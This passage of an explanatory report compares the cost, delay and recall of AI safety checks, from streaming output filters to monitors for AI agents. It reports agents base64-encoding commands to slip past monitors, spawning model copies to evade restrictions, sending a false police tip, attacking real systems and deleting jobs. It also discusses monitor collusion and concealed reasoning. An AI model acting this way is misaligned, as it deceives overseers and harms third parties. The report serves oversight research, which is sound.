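| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 3,000 | 12,000 |

A four-second delay therefore lets the user see a long paragraph at 50 tokens a second, or about 3,000 words at 1,000 tokens a second, before the check finishes. Most answers are shorter than 3,000 words. The average answer in Anthropic's 2025 sample had 607 tokens, which a model writing 1,000 tokens a second would finish in 0.6 seconds. A four-second check would then finish after the answer was complete, even though the operator had meant it to interrupt the answer.

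Microsoft sets its limit in characters, so the limit becomes harder to meet as models speed up. The filter has about 4.4 seconds before a model running at 50 tokens a second writes another 1,000 characters, but only 0.22 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second. If the filter can't work that fast, the service has to slow the text down to stay within the limit.

How much the exposure matters depends on who receives the text. In four seconds, a model writing 50 tokens a second produces about 150 words, but someone who reads four words a second gets through only about 16. Removing the text at that point spares an ordinary reader most of it. Removal doesn't help if a user who wanted the forbidden instructions has recorded the stream, or if another program has already acted on the text.

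### What holding costs readers, callers and agents

When a service holds output to check it, the reader waits mostly at the start. Suppose the service holds chunks of 220 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second. The reader waits 4.4 seconds for the model to write the first chunk, plus the time for the check. Reading that chunk takes about 40 seconds, and the next one arrives long before the reader finishes. A smaller first chunk would shorten the initial wait.

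The checks can run while the model writes. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds each sentence until a classifier has passed it, while the model writes the next one. The simulation used answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and checks that took 36 milliseconds each.

Pausing the model for each of the 16 checks, at 36 milliseconds a check, added 576 milliseconds to an answer. Running the checks while the model kept writing added only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, because a ten-token sentence then takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write, longer than a check. At 320 tokens a second, the model finished each sentence in about 31 milliseconds, so the checks fell behind and the added time rose to 102.5 milliseconds. By the same arithmetic, the added time would be about 0.4 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second, when the model would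 need only 0.16 seconds to write the whole answer.

The operator can prevent this backlog by checking larger chunks:

smallest chunk = writing speed × check time

A model running at 1,000 tokens a second generates 36 tokens during a 36-millisecond check. The formula for exposure uses the same product, check time multiplied by generation speed. With a slow check on a fast model, the operator must either show more unchecked text or hold bigger blocks, and only a faster check reduces both.

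Yu and colleagues measured the delay at the end of an answer. The filter still has to hold the first words until the sentence is complete, which takes half a second at 20 tokens a second.

Half a second is hardly noticeable to a reader, but it is awkward in a spoken conversation, where people usually reply within a fraction of a second. Chunks of 220 tokens would add 4.4 seconds of silence to each reply, or 44 seconds to a call with ten replies. A voice service therefore needs short chunks, which give the filter less context. The service also can't take back a sentence the caller has heard. Yu and colleagues tested only text and point out that harmful audio may lack clear sentence boundaries where a filter could check it.

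An agent has to finish writing a command before running it, so holding the text adds only the time for the check. But the agent has to wait during that time, whereas a person can read one chunk of streamed text while the next is checked. If a task has 200 commands and each check takes half a second, the checks add 100 seconds. That makes the task 10% longer if each step otherwise takes five seconds. If a faster model and faster tools cut each step to half a second, the same checks double the length of the task.

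### Training a classifier on unfinished text

Li and colleagues tested how well a classifier trained on complete answers judges partial ones. When they ran the 7-billion-parameter model after every new token, the share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged rose from 7% to 37%.

More checks mean more errors, and a fragment can look worse than the finished text, as when an answer describes a crime before explaining how to prevent it. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies two common weaknesses of filters that can't see later text: they block sensitive but harmless answers, and they are less reliable against jailbreaks.

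The remedy is to train filters on labels that mark the word where the harm begins. People find it hard to agree on that word, so researchers have automated the labelling in several ways.

Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence in 29,000 exchanges, and they marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful tokens. They trained their classifier, Streaming Content Monitor, on these labels and on a label for each whole answer. It stops the text after it detects a number of harmful tokens that the operator chooses. Raising that number increased precision from about 84% to 98% but lowered recall from about 99% to 91%. A service that holds its text can use a higher number more safely, because users see none of the text while the classifier checks a few more tokens.

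The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, a free filter from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a more elaborate method. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains that several language models complete each training answer from every possible stopping point. A token counts as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the completions are harmful and a separate model also classifies the text so far as unsafe. In use, the filter acts only after two unsafe tokens in a row, so one odd score can't stop an answer.

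*Predict, Don't React* drops the second condition. Its classifier, StreamGuard, learns to predict the average harmfulness of 16 possible continuations, so it can give a high score to "To build a bomb, first you must" before any instructions appear. This risks stopping an answer that would have turned into a refusal or a history lesson, but in a test on harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5%, almost the same as the 4.6% for Qwen3Guard.

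### How early the filters act

The published results on timing look good, though each team measured something different.

| Filter | Result |
|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | Stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | Raised its first flag in the sentence that people had marked in about 86% of cases |
| StreamGuard | Raised its first flag by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6% of cases, later in 2.5% and never in 4.9% |
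| SentGuard | Caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences |

On the test that StreamGuard's developers used, Qwen3Guard was on time in 89.9% of cases and missed 7.9%.

This test is easier than it sounds, because in 91% of its examples the harm starts in the first sentence. A filter could score high by doing well only on answers that comply immediately. The test also contains only harmful answers, so a filter that flagged everything at the first word would always be on time.

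Results are weaker when the harm develops slowly. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is long and informal. Qwen3Guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in only 66.8% of examples that included such reasoning. SentGuard caught about 55% of harmful examples of this kind in the first sentence and 90% by the second.

*PGuard* (2026), also from Alibaba, presents a filter that reads the guarded model's internal signals. Not counting the harmful answers it missed, the filter flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of their tokens. In a 2,000-token answer, that 10% is 200 tokens, which may be enough to contain the dangerous part.

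### What accuracy they lose

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds that streaming lowers F1, the score that combines precision and recall, by about two points on average. On English answers, the largest filter that reads complete answers scored 83.9, and the largest streaming filter scored 81.1. *PGuard* reports a larger gap from a retest on a different mix of answers, with scores of 86.6 and 83.0.

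Streaming Content Monitor did less well in the same retest. Li and colleagues reported a score of about 97 for the largest version on their own data, and the retest confirmed that figure. But the average over eight collections of answers was 78, and the score on one of them was 59. The filter had probably learned the style of its training examples as well as the signs of harm.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) avoids token labels by looking for safety-related patterns inside a language model. In the retest, it wrongly flagged 44% of harmless answers on sensitive subjects. The researchers had to choose its settings themselves because no official ones were available, so this result may understate its accuracy. The result still suggests that the expensive labels are worth having.

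False alarms are the bigger obstacle to everyday use. SentGuard wrongly flagged 7.4% of the harmless answers in its tests. On a sample of real chatbot conversations that the retest treated as harmless, Qwen3Guard's streaming version stopped 1.9% of answers and Streaming Content Monitor stopped 9.1%, though some of those stops may have been justified. Even the lower rate would mean about 19,000 interrupted answers per million, compared with 500 refusals per million requests for Anthropic's latest classifiers. Part of the gap is probably because these filters also look for violence, sexual content, insults and much else. A general filter would probably need a second check before stopping an answer.

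### What the filter adds to the bill

A filter costs roughly the same whether the text comes from an expensive model or a cheap one, so its share of the bill varies widely with the model's price. The table uses round prices for illustration, since only the ratios matter: $0.20 per million tokens the filter reads, $25 per million tokens the expensive model writes, and $0.40 per million tokens the cheap one writes.

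| What the filter reads | Filter cost per million tokens written | Share of the expensive model's output price | Share of the cheap model's output price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer, once | $0.20 | 0.8% | 50% |
| The answer and a prompt twice as long | $0.60 | 2.4% | 150% |
| A 1,600-token answer, from the beginning again after every 32 tokens | $5.10 | 20% | 1,275% |

The true shares would be somewhat lower, because customers also pay for the tokens in their prompts. But the same filter is a minor expense for one service and costs more than the model for the other.

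The last row shows why streaming filters need a design that avoids repeated work. A 1,600-token answer contains 50 chunks of 32 tokens. An ordinary classifier that starts again at each chunk reads 32 tokens, then 64, then 96 and so on, for a total of 40,800, or 25.5 times the length of the answer. Qwen3Guard's streaming version keeps its earlier calculations and reads each token once. An ordinary classifier could avoid some of the repeated work if its software also stored earlier calculations.

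Measurements of computing costs show the same pattern as these prices. *PGuard* reports that running a separate large filter can multiply the cost of serving a model by up to 2.7. Its own filter, which reuses the model's calculations as a probe does, reduced the output of a 122-billion-parameter model by only 0.8% to 2.3%.

A service that runs a cheap model and has no access to its internal signals can still use a smaller filter. Qwen3Guard's smallest streaming version, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 79.2 on English answers, about two points below the 8-billion version. StreamGuard's 1-billion version missed 5.5% of harmful answers in the timing test, compared with 4.9% for its 8-billion version. If a filter's price falls in proportion to its size, using either of these smaller versions would save more than 80% with a small loss of accuracy.

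Stopping harmful answers early means the model generates less text, but this barely offsets the cost. SentGuard saved between 64 and 451 tokens per harmful answer, depending on the test. If one answer in 1,000 were harmful, the average saving would be less than half a token per answer. For a stopped answer, Microsoft still charges the customer for the prompt and everything the model wrote before the filter cut it off.

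### "Nothing, Forever" and the filter that was not running

These costs don't explain one of the best-known failures of filtering on a live stream. "Nothing, Forever", an endless, computer-generated parody of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, began on Twitch in December 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 models wrote the dialogue, and synthetic voices read it out. On 6 February 2023, Twitch suspended the channel for 14 days after the main character made transphobic remarks in a stand-up routine.

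The show's makers, Mismatch Media, said that their usual model, Davinci, had been failing that night, so they had switched to Curie, an older and less capable model, to keep the show on air. At first they said that OpenAI's moderation tools had worked with Davinci but not with Curie. They later corrected this, saying they had mistakenly believed they were using OpenAI's moderation system. They promised to connect it before the show returned and to look for a second system as a backup.

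The show's first two months, or nearly that, without a suspension showed only that Davinci seldom wrote anything bad enough to get the channel suspended, though it is easy to see why the makers took them as evidence that the filter worked. A working text filter would have applied the same standard to Curie's lines as to Davinci's, because it does not depend on which model wrote them.

Holding the text would also have been easy. The dialogue existed in writing before the characters spoke it, so the software could have checked each line without viewers noticing a delay. OpenAI's moderation tool was free for developers to use on its models' output. The makers could have discovered the problem at any time with a private test, by feeding the system a line the filter should block and seeing whether a character said it.

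## Reviewing AI agents after they have acted

Programmers at OpenAI use AI agents that write and run code on the company's own systems. After a session ends, another model checks what the agent did for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the user or the company wanted. Because the session is over, this monitor can judge it as a whole. OpenAI described the monitor in March 2026 in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment*.

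### What OpenAI's monitor reads and finds

The monitor reads the agent's trajectory, the full record of its work on a task, including messages, commands, results and the agent's written reasoning. In March the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

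A single step often looks harmless without the steps around it. For example, some agents got commands past monitors by encoding them in base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. Programmers often use base64, so it is suspicious mainly when the same command has already been refused in plain text. Other agents called a second copy of the model to get around a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI thought most of this happened because the agents were too eager to finish the user's task. It had found no sabotage and no scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims.

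The monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories in five months, according to IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, but many of these conversations were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level.

If "tens of millions" means 30 million, the monitor raised one moderate alert per 30,000 trajectories, or six or seven a day. Reviewers who spent an hour on each would have needed about 1,000 hours, little more than one full-time job. A monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of trajectories would have given them 30,000 false alerts. The published totals don't show whether alerts were rare because the agents rarely misbehaved or because the monitor missed most of what they did wrong.

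The 99.9% also covers only coding traffic. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) explains that staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks in July and August examining the system, partly to estimate how much agent activity it covered. METR found that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, was eligible for monitoring, according to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026). For other internal agents running on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

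A monitor misses any misbehaviour in trajectories it doesn't read. If agents misbehaved equally often in read and unread trajectories, a monitor that caught 90% of the misbehaviour in those it read would catch only 68% to 85% of the total at those lower coverage rates.

### What it costs to read a whole trajectory

OpenAI does not appear to have published the monitor's overhead, but the kind of prices that developers charge customers can give a rough idea. The estimates below assume that both the agent and the monitor cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. They also assume that rereading text costs a tenth of the normal price if the provider has stored the earlier calculations.

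Under these assumptions, a monitor that has the same prices as the agent and reads each token once can't cost more than the agent did, apart from the verdict it writes. The agent has already processed every token in its trajectory at least once, either reading it at $3 per million or writing it at $15. If the monitor's prices were twice the agent's, the limit would be 200% of the agent's cost.

The overhead should usually be well below the ceiling, because the agent rereads its own history before every step:

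agent's cost = new text read + text written + earlier text reread at each step

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, 300 written by the agent and 700 returned by its tools. The agent then rereads 45,000 tokens over 10 steps and 19.9 million over 200 steps. For the table, suppose also that the monitor writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning each time it reviews a trajectory.

| Length of the trajectory | Agent's cost | One review at the end | Review every 10 steps, from the beginning each time | Review every 10 steps, with stored calculations |
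|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | $0.08 | $0.06 (75%) | $0.06 (75%) | $0.06 (75%) |
| 50 steps | $0.70 | $0.18 (26%) | $0.60 (86%) | $0.33 (47%) |
| 200 steps | $7.29 | $0.63 (9%) | $6.90 (95%) | $1.77 (24%) |

A longer trajectory costs more to review, but the cost of running the agent grows faster, so a single review costs less relative to running the agent. Repeated reviews lose most of that advantage. A monitor that rereads the whole trajectory so far every ten steps reads 2.1 million tokens to check a 200,000-token trajectory. The same rereading makes ordinary classifiers expensive on streamed text.

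Using several monitors also multiplies the cost. An OpenAI researcher has said that the company checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. At the assumed prices, using three monitors instead of one would raise the overhead on a 50-step trajectory from 26% to 77%. Older models don't necessarily reduce this, since some of them cost more per token than their successors.

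OpenAI's true figure could therefore be anywhere from under 10% to well over 50%, depending mainly on how long the sessions are and how many monitors read them. Even the low end is far above the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports for its weapons classifiers.

One automated review of each of 30 million 50-step trajectories would cost $5.4 million at the assumed prices, though OpenAI pays for its own computing rather than the price it charges customers. An hour of human review for each of the 1,000 alerts would cost $100,000 at $100 an hour. In the estimates for TikTok, by contrast, people cost far more than the software.

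Using a smaller monitor is the obvious way to save money. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection*, a 2026 paper, describes training Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, to read agents' transcripts. The trained model detected scheming better than Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had only written instructions. Those three are small or older models, so the result doesn't show that a trained 27-billion-parameter monitor would match GPT-5.4 Thinking.

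### A model judging its own kind

One objection to OpenAI's design is that the monitor may be the same model as the agent. If GPT-5.4 began to scheme, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 might not report it. Even without collusion, two copies of a model are likely to overlook the same things because they share the same training.

OpenAI's researcher accepted that collusion is a concern and said the company needs to measure it, but still thought the most powerful models were the best choice for now. Most of the misbehaviour OpenAI sees is an obsession with completing the task, or with appearing to complete it.

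That is a good answer for overeager agents, because a monitor's task is to find misbehaviour, and an excessive drive to complete that task should make it report too much, if anything. It is a poor answer for scheming, which the highest alert level is meant to catch. OpenAI's five months without an alert at that level could mean that its models never schemed, or that they schemed and the monitor withheld the alerts.

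Using several models helps only if their faults differ. Small models are often distilled from large ones and could inherit their faults. A monitor from another developer would be more independent. If it were openly available, like Qwen, OpenAI could run it itself without sending confidential code to a competitor.

The agent's own words can also mislead a monitor. In one case, an automated script kept asking an OpenAI model for the time. After hundreds of repetitions, the model began to answer with commands, including one to delete a folder of security keys without asking. These answers looked like prompt injection, which is text written to hijack another model that reads it. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to extreme confusion, but its researcher said the company should watch for agents that try prompt injection on a monitor.

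Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and give the software that records and displays them the same protection as any critical security system. He writes that agents have so far been fairly bad at hiding what they do, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. OpenAI's monitor depends on agents continuing to leave such evidence.

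### Why employee reports are a weak test

OpenAI's main evidence for the monitor's recall is that it flagged every case employees had reported independently, along with others nobody had reported. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. "Offline" in the title refers to checks made after the fact.

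Suppose agents misbehave in 100 sessions, obviously in 20 and subtly in 80. Employees report 10 of the obvious cases. A monitor that flags all 20 obvious cases and none of the subtle ones has caught every case that employees reported, but its recall is only 20%.

The number of reports also matters, but the accounts of the results don't give it. If there were only ten, a monitor with 74% recall would have a 5% chance of catching all of them. This calculation assumes that the reported cases are typical of the rest, which GovAI doubts.

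Planting known attacks is a better test, because the company knows how many there are. OpenAI and Anthropic do this with synthetic transcripts. GovAI complains that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag the planted attacks, but not how many reach a human reviewer after later filtering. If monitors flagged 90% of attacks, the filters kept 80% of those, and reviewers escalated 90% of what they received, only about 65% of the attacks would be escalated.

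Planted attacks are a good test only if they resemble what a misaligned model would really do. OpenAI's researcher argued that a model would have to plan an attack before using it, and that the monitor should see the planning because current models' written reasoning is easy to follow and they seem unable to control it. The researcher also called it a high priority to train models to obscure their reasoning and test whether the monitor still works. Until OpenAI publishes such a test, the monitor's recall against a model that is trying to hide is unknown.

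GovAI wants companies to publish the share of output they monitor for each type of use, the time between an attack and its detection, how many planted attacks reach reviewers, and how many of those the reviewers escalate. Some people worry that future models could learn from such figures how closely they are monitored. OpenAI's researcher thought it was more important to make monitoring an industry norm. A percentage for each type of use reveals fairly little, while a list of the exact tools that escape monitoring would be much more useful to a model trying to avoid detection.

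### How long an agent can go on

An OpenAI incident report that Rein links to records the delays after an agent used DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses, to reach a chatbot outside the company. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run stopped 2.5 hours after that.

So the human response accounted for almost 90% of the delay, much as in TikTok's self-harm broadcast. An agent that takes one step every five seconds can take 1,800 steps in 2.5 hours. The agent was still running when the alert came, so the monitor must have been checking at least some unfinished trajectories by then. Letting the software pause runs for human review would have removed most of the delay, but it would also have interrupted some harmless work.

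Whether a delay like this is acceptable depends on whether the harm can be undone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately for the company's internal agents. A reviewer who finds a hidden flaw in last night's code can remove it before anyone uses the program, but can't recall a confidential file once it is on the public internet.

A late review is also better suited to some kinds of misbehaviour. If an agent deliberately does slightly poor work, a check on single actions may find nothing to stop, and the pattern may show up only across many sessions. A faster monitor would help more with deletions and leaks. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that lower latency could eventually allow OpenAI to check actions before agents take them.

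### Checking each action before it runs

To limit delay and cost, auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code sends only some of the agent's actions to a classifier. The agent can read and search files without this check because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files in the project's folder unchecked, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer go to the classifier, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

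The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model outputs a single token, to block or to allow, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it blocks, the same model reasons about the case before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' ordinary tool calls, real cases of agents going beyond what the user wanted, and invented attempts to leak data.

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
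|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions stopped, in 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real overeager ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 1,000 invented data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage correctly caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

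The 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 tool calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. Auto mode would be unusable for long tasks if each block ended the session, but a false alarm usually requires only one retry. This makes low precision tolerable, even if one action in 1,000 were dangerous and only about 17% of blocks were correct.

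The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and hostile instructions on a web page don't reach the classifier. Accuracy on the overeager cases fell when the engineers restored the omitted text, perhaps because a short record is easier to judge.

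The shorter record should also save a lot of money. At the prices assumed for OpenAI's monitor, reading the full record before each of 200 steps would cost $6.57, or 90% of the agent's bill, even with stored calculations. If user messages and commands make up a tenth of the text, the first stage would cost about $0.66, or 9% of the agent's bill. The second stage reads the same text with a different final instruction, so it can reuse almost all of the first stage's calculations. If it reviewed 17 of the 200 actions and wrote 500 tokens on each, it would add $0.18 instead of the $0.64 it would add without the reuse. The total of $0.84 is only a third more than the cost of one full review at the end, and the actual total would be lower because many actions skip the classifier.

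OpenAI's monitor reads an agent's reasoning, while auto mode checks its actions, so the two miss nearly opposite things. If an agent writes down a bad intention and then takes harmless-looking steps, auto mode will probably miss it, but OpenAI's monitor may catch it. If the agent hides its intention, auto mode can still stop a plainly destructive command. Anthropic calls the two methods complementary.

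Whether a 17% miss rate is an improvement depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic says that auto mode is clearly better for people who had switched off permission requests, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully checked each one. Few users seem to check that carefully. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3% of requests to approve an action, compared with 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

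An outside test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios built from four tasks, with instructions that varied in how much could go wrong and how risky the setting was. Claude Code took 253 actions, and Claude Opus, with human verification, judged that auto mode should have stopped 142 of them. Auto mode missed 115 of those 142 (81%) and wrongly blocked 22 of the other 111.

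The test used deliberately difficult instructions, so its 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real sessions. The classifier missed 70% of the actions it checked, or 64 actions. The other 51 misses were of a type that auto mode always allows, so they never reached the classifier, and a better one wouldn't have caught them. Anthropic's rule is based on the assumption that edits inside a project are easy to reverse, but the test suggests that they can still go well beyond what the user asked for.

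### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about the case, and the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description.

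Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, 83 days later. Fortune published the Associated Press's account as *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and CP24's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) reports that the police confirmed the incident. The police had marked the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

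The model had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid sending forms. A blocking check that only compared actions with those instructions might well have let the tip through. But a reviewer who read the trajectory would probably have noticed that the model had submitted a witness statement about something it had not witnessed. The more likely failure is that no person or machine reviewed the trajectory for weeks, though the press accounts don't explain the delay.

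The tip was one of several incidents in the disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had also exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to get data available only for a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had found a way past a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

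More serious incidents had already gone unnoticed because too little was reviewed. Earlier in the year, Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find such cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

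*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, notes that these attacks happened in a part of Anthropic's traffic of which monitors sampled only 0.2%. At that rate, the chance of sampling at least one of four bad runs is about 0.8%. The blog also mentions an unmonitored agent that deleted other jobs, which staff noticed only from the effects, and a gap in the company's chemical and biological weapons classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. As with "Nothing, Forever", the company wrongly believed that its check was running everywhere it should.

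Searching all the transcripts afterwards need not be very expensive. If the 481 million transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens each, reading them all would cost about $1 million with a small model priced at $0.20 per million tokens, or about $14 million with a large one priced at $3. Such a search works only if the evidence is in the transcripts. Anthropic found that Claude had not tried to conceal its actions in any of the cybersecurity incidents.

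Anthropic has added stronger measures since the cybersecurity incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October disclosure, the company also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

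Cutting off internet access prevents this kind of harm even if every classifier fails. It also stops harmless runs, as Kuaishou's shutdown stopped legitimate streams, and makes some tests less informative, because a copy of a few websites is a poor substitute for the real internet. Weak monitoring therefore keeps Anthropic from doing some research, and no figure for overhead will include that loss.

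### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

In its August risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this is right (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But METR based its agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or the models' training.

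METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. That supports GovAI's complaint that outsiders can't judge these systems from what companies publish.

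If METR is right about why the risk is low, the reassurance is temporary. More capable models could do more harm and might hide it better, so safety would depend more on the same monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during Anthropic's review. The veto probably did not soften the review much, since the verdict on the monitoring was unfavourable. METR expects different terms for future reviews because Anthropic has announced a new arrangement that gives independent evaluators deeper access to information.

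## How checking costs grow, and how much monitoring compute is affordable

The cases so far differ in what the operator checks, how quickly it checks, and who pays for it. In the table, "est." marks a figure that depends on prices or wages assumed in earlier sections.

| Case | Share checked | Delay | Machine cost | Human cost | Known misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Live, Christchurch, 2019 | Unpublished | At least 29 minutes | Unpublished | About 15,000 reviewers for all of Facebook | The entire 17-minute broadcast |
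| Twitch video, Buffalo, 2022 | Unpublished | Under 2 minutes | Unpublished | Unpublished | Copies on other sites |
| Live channels under China's 1:50 rule | 1.2 seconds a minute per channel | About 2 hours to stop the flood on Kuaishou | Outside the rule | 30 cents per channel-hour at $15 an hour (est.) | Short or spoken violations |
| TikTok's live-video classifier | Every stream, in 20-second clips | Up to about 40 seconds | 0.06 cents per stream-hour (est.) | 9 cents per stream-hour (est.) | 33% of violating clips at 80% precision |
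| Twitch's AutoMod for chat | Over 80% of channels use it | Holds the message first | Unpublished | Unpaid volunteers | 78% of hateful messages in an audit |
| Qwen3Guard on streamed text | All of the answer | Usually within the sentence where the harm starts | 0.8% to 50% of the model's output price (est.) | None | 7.9% of harmful answers in a timing test |
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers | Every exchange, 5.5% of them twice | While the model writes | About 1% of the model's compute | Unpublished | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
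| OpenAI's monitor for internal agents | 99.9% of coding traffic in March 2026 | 30 minutes to human review of serious cases | Under 10% to over 50% of the agents' cost (est.) | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months | Unknown |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Commands, web requests and edits outside the project | Checks before the action | 12% of the agent's cost in a long session (est.) | Few approvals | 17% of overeager actions |
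| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | 0.2% | Found in a later search | $1 million to $14 million for the search (est.) | Unpublished | Attacks on real systems |

Of the companies in the table, only Anthropic has published how much its checks add to its computing costs. Most other cost entries are estimates, head counts or blanks, so nobody can rank these systems by value for money. The pattern in delays is clearer, with software usually taking seconds or minutes and steps that waited for a person taking from under two minutes to about two hours.

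### A model of the bill

One formula covers most of these systems:

total cost = volume × (machine cost per item + flagged share × cost of one human review)

The flagged share here is the share of all items that reach a person, after any second check by software.

Suppose a chat service handles 100 million exchanges a day and spends one cent producing each. Its automatic checks add 1%, or $10,000 a day. One exchange in 100,000 goes to a reviewer, who spends five minutes on it at $30 an hour, so 1,000 reviews cost $2,500 a day. The table shows what happens if volume then grows 4.6-fold a year.

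| Year | Exchanges a day | Machine cost a day | Reviews a day, if the flagged share stays the same | Flagged share, if the staff stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 million | $10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 460 million | $46,000 | 4,600 | 1 in 460,000 |
| 2 | 2.1 billion | $212,000 | 21,200 | 1 in 2.1 million |
| 3 | 9.7 billion | $973,000 | 97,300 | 1 in 9.7 million |

The machine bill grows 97-fold in three years, but so does the cost of producing the exchanges, and the overhead is still 1%. Volume cancels out:

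overhead = checking cost per token ÷ producing cost per token

The percentage holds only if both costs per token and the escalation rate stay the same. It rises if the guarded model gets cheaper and the classifier doesn't, or if the operator adds subjects to check. It can also fall when an agent's session is longer. In the earlier estimates, a single review at the end of a session cost 26% of a 50-step session but only 9% of a 200-step one.

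Human review isn't tied to the computing bill in this way. If one exchange in 100,000 is flagged for review, the service needs about 10 reviewers per day in year 0 and more than 1,000 in year 3. To keep the original 10, it must cut the flagged share by a factor of 4.6 every year, or about 97 over three years.

As computing gets cheaper, human review makes up a larger share of the bill. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At the slowest of those rates, the example's machine bill would shrink to about $1,300 a day by year 3, despite the growth in volume. Human review would then make up more than 99% of the total, compared with 20% at the start. An operator would probably spend some of the savings on a better classifier, since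 the original would face stronger models and more practised attackers.

The formula leaves out harm that the checks miss, which also grows with volume. If one exchange in a million is harmful and the checks catch 90%, the service misses 10 a day in year 0 and 973 a day in year 3, even though recall and the percentage of compute used for checks stay the same. To keep the number at 10, recall would have to rise to 99.9%.

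### How far the flagged share can fall

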